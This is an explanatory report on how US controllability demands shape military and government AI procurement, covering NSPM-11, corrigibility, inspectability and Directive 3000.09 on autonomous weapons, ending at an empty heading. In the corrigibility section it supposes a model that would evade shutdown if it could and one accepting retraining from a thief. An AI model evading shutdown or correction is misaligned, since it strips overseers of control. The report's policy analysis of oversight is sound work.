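# How state demands for controllability shape the AI systems governments buy and deploy

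## What governments mean by controllable AI, and how they buy it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from summarising documents to planning military operations, and they buy much of it from private companies. Armed forces in particular require that the AI they buy stay under control. This means that people must be able to judge what a system does and stop it, that someone must be able to test and audit it, and that no outsider may switch it off or restrict it while the government depends on it.

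These demands can conflict, and they leave open what kind of AI a state gets when it insists on control, and who controls that AI. Developers might respond by building AI that accepts correction and that outsiders can inspect. They might equally build AI that obeys whoever holds it, while people outside the government see little of what it does.

The United States supplies most of the public evidence. Its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025, buys more technology than any other part of the federal government. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), its contract requirements can become de facto rules that spread beyond military systems. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of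 the National Security Agency, points out that American national security agencies now depend on computing infrastructure and models that private firms built and the government could not reproduce.

### What the government buys

The company that makes or supplies an AI system, the vendor, delivers a set of parts, and different people can change different parts.

The core of an AI system is a trained model. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and, with some skill, retrain it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Those refusals also come from the weights, so every copy has them until someone retrains the model to remove them.

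Runtime safeguards work outside the model. They include classifiers (programs that flag or block forbidden requests and answers) and system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything). Whoever runs the servers can update these safeguards quickly without changing the model's weights.

The usage policy is the vendor's contractual list of what customers may not do with its model. It does not itself block any use, and the vendor has to learn of a breach before it can act. The government's response to such policies is the any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets it use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the usage policy forbids. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that standard any-lawful-use language be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services within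 180 days.

Two further parts, hosting and updates, are easy to overlook. The weights can be held in the vendor's cloud, in the government's own data centre, or on an "edge" device in the field, such as a drone. A vendor that hosts the model can usually replace it or its safeguards later without help, but a vendor that has handed over the weights needs the customer's cooperation.

A government can therefore have permission to use a model while the vendor keeps practical control of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". However, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, not on edge devices, keeps "full discretion" over its runtime safeguards, and has staff with security clearances working on the deployment. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies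 have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, asked which term prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on contract language that neither party has published.

### How a requirement reaches a product

A requirement begins as policy and has to pass through several offices before it affects any software. The best documented American example concerns political bias and has little to do with control, but a demand for controllability would go through the same process.

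On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to buy only large language models (systems trained on text to produce text) that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order gave contracting officers almost no guidance on what to write, but Russell Vought, the White House budget director, supplied instructions that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). When an agency issues a solicitation for a language model (the document that invites offers and states what the agency wants), it must ask the vendor for a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data (a "card"), guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased output. For more delicate uses, it may also ask about training, system prompts, filters, bias tests and any changes the vendor made to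 satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights.

Vought advised agencies to label these requirements in their contracts as "material" to eligibility and payment. The label is meant to give agencies grounds to terminate a contract for default (the vendor's failure to perform) if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

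How much an agency can write into a contract depends on how it buys. Tillipman lists the common purchasing routes, which differ a good deal in whose terms apply.

| Route | What happens | Whose terms usually apply |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook) | The agency buys AI as ordinary software | The vendor's standard terms, usage policy included |
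| Add-on to an existing licence | AI arrives as a feature of software the agency already uses | Those of the original licence |
| Government-wide schedule | The agency orders under a master agreement that the General Services Administration negotiated | Those of the master agreement |
| Negotiated procurement (Part 15) | The agency bargains over tailored terms, slowly and at some expense | Those the agency can obtain, with wide latitude |
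| Other transaction | The parties sign an agreement outside the Regulation, often for a prototype | Whatever the two sides agree |

In 2025 the Pentagon took the last of these routes with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in agreements worth up to $200 million each. Tillipman (2026) observes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model reaches soldiers inside another company's platform, a private contract between the two companies may govern its use. The developer's own agreement with the government may then determine little about how the model is used.

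Testing should show whether the product meets the clause. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it does the intended job in its intended setting. An official must then grant an authorization to operate, the formal permission to run a system on a government network. A requirement can lapse at this point even if it is in the contract. Hegseth's strategy treats slow authorizations, testing and contracting as "blockers". It creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth's stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, warns that the power to waive rules is growing while retirements,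 buyouts and staff cuts shrink the workforce needed to use it well.

Agencies can also change a contract's terms when they renew it. Vought told them to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Agencies can terminate a contract as a last resort.

A demand can be slow to reach contracts, and it may change on the way. Vought's instructions only encourage agencies to apply the principles to national security systems. Pentagon buyers received their own templates for solicitations and contracts in a memorandum of 20 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the president's order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration proposed draft contract terms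 that would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", but later removed that requirement, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had commented on the draft.

### The official definitions

"Controllable" has had a formal meaning in American national security policy since 5 June 2026, when Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that Trump blamed for slow adoption and dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum also followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. By then, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

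Trump directed the military and the intelligence agencies to assure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Section 6 of the memorandum defines the four words:

- Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when needed.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.
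- Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failing, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability of a system to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some for which nobody intended it.

The White House definitions of reliability and robustness nearly repeat an international standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had already adopted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The White House definition of reliability omits the words "for a given time interval", which makes it slightly less strict. Its definition of robustness is stricter because it explicitly mentions conditions outside the intended ones.

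The bigger change in policy was in who does the testing. Nguyen notes that under Biden, a civilian body tested frontier models and companies took part voluntarily. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, nonetheless sees more continuity than change in the policy as a whole.

NSPM-11 defines controllability as an ability but doesn't say who should have it. The definition covers both a general monitoring her own battle-management software and a vendor that watches a customer's requests and cuts off the ones it dislikes. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes control by a "controller", a human or some other external agent, and expressly leaves aside who that should be. For government AI, the useful definition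 of a controller is a person or body able to run, alter, restrict or shut off a deployed system, and a system can have several at once. Trump's choice is clear from the rest of NSPM-11, which places authority in the military chain of command and bars vendors from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval.

A second set of terms describes how much a person takes part. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. The Pentagon has its own standard for weapons in Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for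 development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that this definition includes weapons with a human on the loop.

### Corrigibility and inspectability

Two ideas matter to the outcome and have no entry among the memorandum's definitions.

Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, is a system's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to impose it, without resisting. It differs from controllability, which describes what people can do to a system, and a system can have one without the other. An operator who can cut the power controls even a model that would evade shutdown if it could, at least until it gets the chance. A perfectly corrigible model is still out of control if nobody watches it. Corrigibility also differs from plain obedience. A model that accepts retraining from a thief is easy to steer but not corrigible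 in this sense, because the thief isn't entitled to retrain it.

Inspectability is the degree to which someone other than the maker can test a system, read its records and find out why it acted as it did. NIST separates three questions an inspector would ask: what happened in the system (transparency), how it reached a decision (explainability), and why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user (interpretability). NSPM-11 calls for monitoring and testing, which both help answer the first question. But a government can do both entirely in-house and leave an outside auditor without any records to examine.

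Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model on a classified network to rank incoming reports by urgency. The agency holds the weights and retrains the model to favour reports about one region. The retraining works, so the agency can steer the model. But the legislature's auditors have no access to the logs and the vendor's engineers have no clearance to read them, so nobody outside the agency can find out why the ranking changed.

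In a different version of this case, auditors can read every log and a duty officer can shut the model down in a second, so it is controllable by the White House definition. Yet no one, including its developers, can explain why it put a particular warning at the bottom of the list. The model might be reliable, ranking reports with the same accuracy every day, while the agency uses the ranking for surveillance that the law forbids. Or it might accept correction without resistance but run on a network that its vendor can no longer access, when only the vendor's staff know how to correct it.

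### From purchase requirement to better AI: five premises

Some writers on military law see purchasing as a way to improve AI before it is built. Anke Allenhöfer is a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), she argues that a government should state its demands before it awards a contract, because developers choose the architecture, training data and means of human oversight early, and later changes are expensive. She would exclude any product that fails a legal requirement, give extra credit in the scoring for qualities such as explainability and auditability, and require the supplier to accept new reviews whenever the system changes substantially. She concedes that companies will spend money on such qualities only if governments reward them consistently.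 If several large buyers did, she expects manufacturers would build the same features into everything they sell.

Applied to control, this reasoning needs five premises, and each can fail while the other four hold.

1. The demand is specific. A vendor must be able to tell what would satisfy it. A contract that asks for "controllable" AI could mean an off switch, a complete log or a right to retrain the model, and a vendor free to choose will probably choose the cheapest.

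2. The state enforces it. Somebody has to test the product, withhold permission to operate if it fails, and be willing to lose the supplier. A precise clause is worth little if a waiver board sets it aside or no office has the staff to check.

3. Vendors change their products to meet it. They could also decline the business, persuade the buyer to relax the terms, or find that what they already sell complies.

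4. The change is in the system and not only in the paperwork. The four items that Vought requires at a minimum are documents and a complaints channel, and a vendor could supply them all without altering a single weight.

5. The controller is itself answerable. A court, a legislature or an independent auditor must be able to learn what the controller did with the system and to impose consequences. If the first four premises hold and this one fails, the state gets exactly the control it paid for, and so does anyone who misuses the state's authority. Horowitz makes a similar point about NSPM-11, whose provisions on human accountability he largely approves: they work only if the people who enforce them respect institutional checks and balances.

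## Human judgment over the use of force: Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons are a good test of the first premise, that a demand for control must be specific, because the Pentagon has had since 2012 to work out what it wants from them. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The update was due because the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years.

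The main rule in Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not define "appropriate". It defines three kinds of weapon and sets design and testing duties for all of them. Only some need senior approval, so a weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets before anyone builds it.

### Three kinds of weapon

A weapon system is autonomous if it selects its own targets after activation, meaning that it identifies the particular object or group to attack. A drone that takes off, navigates and searches an area by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses its targets.

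An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator's approval, but its operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software can still find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to impact. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further help. The crew's tactics and procedures must maximize the likelihood that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, detects only targets the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile.

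Real weapons can be hard to classify, as examples in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* show. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but human operators largely piloted them until the final dive. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more contested. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its strike missions in full, but some analysts concluded that it had acted alone in Libya, where it attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. STM disputes this.

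### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, corrects both mistakes and traces them to news reports. Horowitz also told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

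Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who cited Directive 3000.09 to support the view that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a weapon with nobody in the loop after activation, and much of the remaining text explains how to get such a weapon approved.

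The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed such weapons, though they have said it may have to if its competitors do. If keeping a human in the loop is only a practice, the Pentagon can drop it without changing the directive.

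The directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon. Judgment covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. Suppose a naval commander knows that a weapon attacks any vessel with a certain military radar, so she sends it into waters that civilian ships avoid and limits its mission to two hours. She has exercised human judgment over the use of force, even though nobody will approve the individual attacks. The directive contains no scale for determining whether that level of judgment was "appropriate."

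### What developers have to build and test

If nobody has to approve each attack, much of the control must come from limits that people set beforehand. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators need an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Developers must also add anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity to prevent outside interference.

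The 2023 version added a requirement that designers choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain. This goes further than the monitoring and testing in NSPM-11, because a weapon that only its maker can explain would not meet the requirement. However, the relevant personnel can all be Pentagon staff, and the directive gives courts and outside auditors no right of inspection.

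Weapons must go through verification, validation and realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges in complex conditions. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before a weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that this reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors".

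This reprogramming requirement is the closest the directive comes to demanding AI that people can correct, and a test can show that a product fails it. But it does not quite require corrigibility, because a weapon that accepted new software from anyone who plugged in a laptop would pass. Only the separate anti-tamper rules would prohibit such a weapon.

If a software change after the first operational trials gives the weapon a new operating state, testers have to examine how it behaves in that state. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as covering changes from machine learning. That reading would make it harder to certify a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

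The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The principle most directly related to control, "governable", requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander deliberately orders an attack on a forbidden target and the weapon carries it out, the engineering has not failed by this definition. The directive's technical requirements guard against unintended behaviour by the weapon, so they offer little protection against such an order. The directive separately requires everyone who authorises, directs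 or operates a weapon to follow the law of war.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points. The first is before formal development, which for most projects begins after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and plans. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

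The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief as a reviewer. By then, trials must have shown that operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual interface and training. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or how the system is used that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished a full review.

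Many weapons skip this process, depending on their intended use.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attack; objects as targets, not people | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels; objects as targets, not people | No |
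| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic means, such as some electronic attack, against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Yes, twice |
| An approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms, missions, targets or environment have changed substantially | Yes, twice again |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new. The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected crewed platforms or staffed installations. A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from incoming missiles would have needed that review in 2012 but no longer does.

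The organisation that wants a weapon makes the first decision about which category it falls into. Military departments submit weapons for review when they think the directive requires it. If they think a weapon is exempt, the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require them to document why, before development and again before fielding. A working group from several Pentagon offices can advise on doubtful cases, but only if a department or agency asks.

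In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the process. Carter's 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 version drops that restriction. The practical difference may be small, because another paragraph still requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they acquire or modify.

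Congress has since passed laws that let it check on the reviewers and learn of waivers, but they don't give the public the same information. The Congressional Research Service lists three such laws. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it. The 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of every waiver.

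### What falls outside the directive

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Horowitz told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the exclusion of cyber systems probably dated from the 2012 version and the Pentagon saw no need to change it because other policies govern them. He also told reporters that the directive does not apply to early science and technology work. A laboratory can therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon for years before the first senior review.

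For language models, the most important exclusion is for systems "that are not weapon systems". AI that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to a planning staff is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. The use of AI in the campaign came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that reportedly outdated data had labelled a military facility.

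As long as an operator selects the target, a missile fired on such advice is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, no matter how much software contributed to the selection. Meeting the human-judgment rule then depends entirely on the operator's decision, and studies of how people supervise machines give reason to doubt that this is always enough.

Just Security says the same gap is widening. Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's three categories. Every rule in the directive applies to a weapon, but when many weapons and sensors share one network, the important choices may happen in the network.

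### A tank formation that scatters

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets. The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of naming each target, but that phrase is harder to apply than it looks. The directive defines it as a "discrete group of potential targets" and gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't qualify.

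Just Security poses a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This definition doesn't settle whether the drones may search the area for the tanks one by one.

At launch the attack was semi-autonomous, because a person had selected a discrete group. Whether it still is after the tanks scatter should depend on how the drones recognise them. If an aircraft overhead had tracked every tank continuously and passed their positions to the swarm, the drones would still be pursuing the same tanks, and the operator's selection would arguably still hold. But if the drones can recognise only tanks in general, they are now searching for members of a class, which the definition excludes. They could attack a tank from a different unit hiding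 in the same wood, and the software would have selected that tank, not the operator. Drawing a boundary around the search area makes such a mistake less likely, but the drones still can't identify which tanks the operator chose.

The rule about intentions helps somewhat, because it requires the swarm to stop or ask the operator if it cannot complete the attack as the commander and operator intended. If the radio link works, the operator can look at the new situation and select targets again. But the directive does not specify how long a selection lasts. If the link is jammed, a cautious designer would make the drones break off, while a bolder one could argue that the commander meant to destroy those tanks wherever they went within the next half hour.

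A sentence in Carter's version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not attack any targets except those an authorised operator had already selected. The version that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved in 2023 omits it. The omission makes less difference because a weapon meant to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior review anyway. Neither version settles whether the scattered tanks count as new targets.

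Developers have to write the code that runs when the drones' cameras no longer show what the operator saw. If the drones break off, they will miss targets, but if they keep searching, the product may become an autonomous weapon that needs approval from three senior officials. Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm, after continuing its search, attacked in a way that violated the law of armed conflict. It recommends that the Pentagon spell out how tightly bounded a target group must be.

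### One drone, two categories

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril, show how the categories can affect design and marketing. According to Just Security, when Anduril's Lattice software links the drones, they can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a swarm in which some hunt for targets and others attack them. Based on these capabilities alone, they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons.

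Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". In the Pentagon's terms, that would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that would need senior review for any mission outside the defensive exemptions. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive reportedly said that when the drone identifies a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. That would put a human in the loop and make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. The evidence is thin because it is a second-hand account of what the seller said about its own product three years ago.

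The directive permits this arrangement because its categories depend on intention. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no mode in which "they are intended to function as" autonomous weapons. A drone that could act alone can therefore qualify if nobody intends to use it that way. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify it outside the exemption.

This gives developers a reason to build the full capability and put an approval step in front of it. In some products the step could be little more than a software setting, which the company or the customer could remove if the rules changed. The demand for human judgment would then have changed the interface and the operating manual but left the underlying system much the same. Whether the approval step was active would still matter to the people on the ground, but a government that wanted to know what it had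 bought would need to inspect the software as well as the sales description. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

### Is "appropriate" a standard?

The American government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberate. In a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

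There is a good argument for a flexible standard. A ship under attack from dozens of missiles has no time for a sailor to approve each interception, so requiring approval could kill the crew. The same requirement would do little harm in a strike that planners have spent a week preparing. A fixed standard would be either too strict for the ship or too loose for the planned strike. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, told NOTUS that the drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

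A standard flexible enough for every context may give a reviewer no grounds for refusing anything. The makers of a drone that needs approval for each shot and of one that finds and attacks targets unsupervised for two days can both call their level of human judgment appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about such weapons. The 2012 version drew nearly the opposite criticism in a Lawfare analysis, for a lack of clarity that "cast a shadow" over the development of military technology. Vagueness could have both effects, since a cautious company may avoid a product because it can't tell whether it would pass review, while a confident one assumes that it will.

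The directive's concrete duties weaken the charge that almost any product can pass. A weapon can fail review because its operators don't understand the interface, because it attacks outside its permitted area, or because engineers need months to correct its software. The directive is therefore fairly specific about engineering and about limits that people can set in advance. It is vague about how much a person must know and decide before a weapon kills someone, which is the question that concerns the public most. The reviewers determine how strict the standard is on that question, and the under secretaries among them answer to a defense secretary whose AI strategy treats slow testing as a "blocker".

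The reviewers' past decisions would help to show whether the phrase has any force, which it would if they had refused a weapon because it left too little to human judgment. But the Pentagon has not even confirmed whether it has developed weapons of this kind, so outsiders can't tell.

### The overdue update

In Section 3(a) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update gives the Pentagon a chance to be more specific. Its stated purpose is "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify whether the directive should require more or less human approval.

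No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the date, or he may have issued a new version without releasing it. In that case, the law on notifying the defence committees would require him to explain the changes to Congress but not to the public. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 on the same 90-day schedule, so part of the policy on military AI may stay secret anyway. The 2023 directive is the latest version that developers without access to unpublished policy can design for.

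Expectations before the deadline were mixed. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was more concerned that any policy would be out of date within six months. Horowitz worried less about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing the human role into law.

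### The Senate's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do roughly that. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that most of the language on autonomy came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

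The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then lists what a system needs:

- supervision by human operators
- a method for intervening or terminating an action
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
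- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Several of these go beyond the 2023 directive. The directive requires tests, audits by relevant personnel and data collection after fielding, but it does not expressly require a record of why a weapon chose a target. An investigator could use such a record to reconstruct the case of the scattered tanks, including whether the drone that fired had matched its target to the original formation or had simply found a tank. The committee would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

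The requirement for supervision could have the largest effect on design. If it means that an operator must be able to watch the weapon and intervene throughout an attack, a drone that seeks targets beyond radio range could not comply, and the law would come close to banning unsupervised autonomous weapons. The committee probably didn't intend that, since Liang reports that it largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If a commander could instead supervise by setting limits before launch, the law would be much closer to the present directive.

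Coons's bill also tried to make "appropriate" more specific. It sorts autonomous weapons into two levels (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. This would at least tie the required judgment to the weapon's level of risk. Liang's account of the committee's draft does not mention the two levels, and NOTUS reports that the draft does not detail what human judgment would look like.

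The draft would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit their use for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would stop the military from using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so that no defense secretary could abolish it by issuing a new directive. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds, would do much of the checking.

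The draft, including its supervision and record-keeping rules, has not become law. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, which it would require to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but an attempt to bring the committee's bill to the Senate floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct. In mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, and POGO expected that the Senate might have only its committee's draft to negotiate from. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still lists only documents from the House stage, and no final act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

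The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo adds that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The 2023 directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would bind the new command. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, which will either send more weapons to the senior reviewers or give the weapons' sponsors more reason to classify them as exempt.

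## When human approval gives real control

Directive 3000.09 leaves control over an AI-recommended strike largely to the operator who approves it, so that control depends heavily on what the operator can learn and do before approving. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

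### What the person approving a strike needs

A person who approves a machine's proposal controls the outcome only if she could have noticed an error and prevented it. For that she needs five things:

- time to examine the proposal
- independent information, meaning evidence that did not come through the machine or from the data it used
- competence in the task, and knowledge of how this particular machine tends to fail
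- authority to refuse, without suffering for it afterwards
- a system that stops when told, before it does the harm

Independent information is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it has since become a school. An AI system nominates it as a target, and the reviewer checks the nomination against the same database. She could spend an hour on the review and still approve the target. Outdated data reportedly led to the American strike on a girls' school in Iran. Whether or not AI nominated the school, checking the same record again would not have revealed the error.

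A purchase requirement can specify an approval button but omit much of what gives the operator real control. The Department of Defense's example of a readily understandable display is one that shows which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. But its directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require evidence from a second source. A screen with a picture, a confidence score and two buttons could satisfy the interface rules.

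A shortage of time may even lower the standard. Just Security includes the time available to engage among the factors that determine what level of human judgment is "appropriate". On that reading, a weapon that gives its operator four seconds to decide does not necessarily breach the rule, because the situation may not allow any longer.

The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to the planning software it now leaves out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said a conventional planning staff contains many specialists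 who check one another's work. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but the planner who receives its answer can hardly find out how it weighed them.

### How people respond to machine advice

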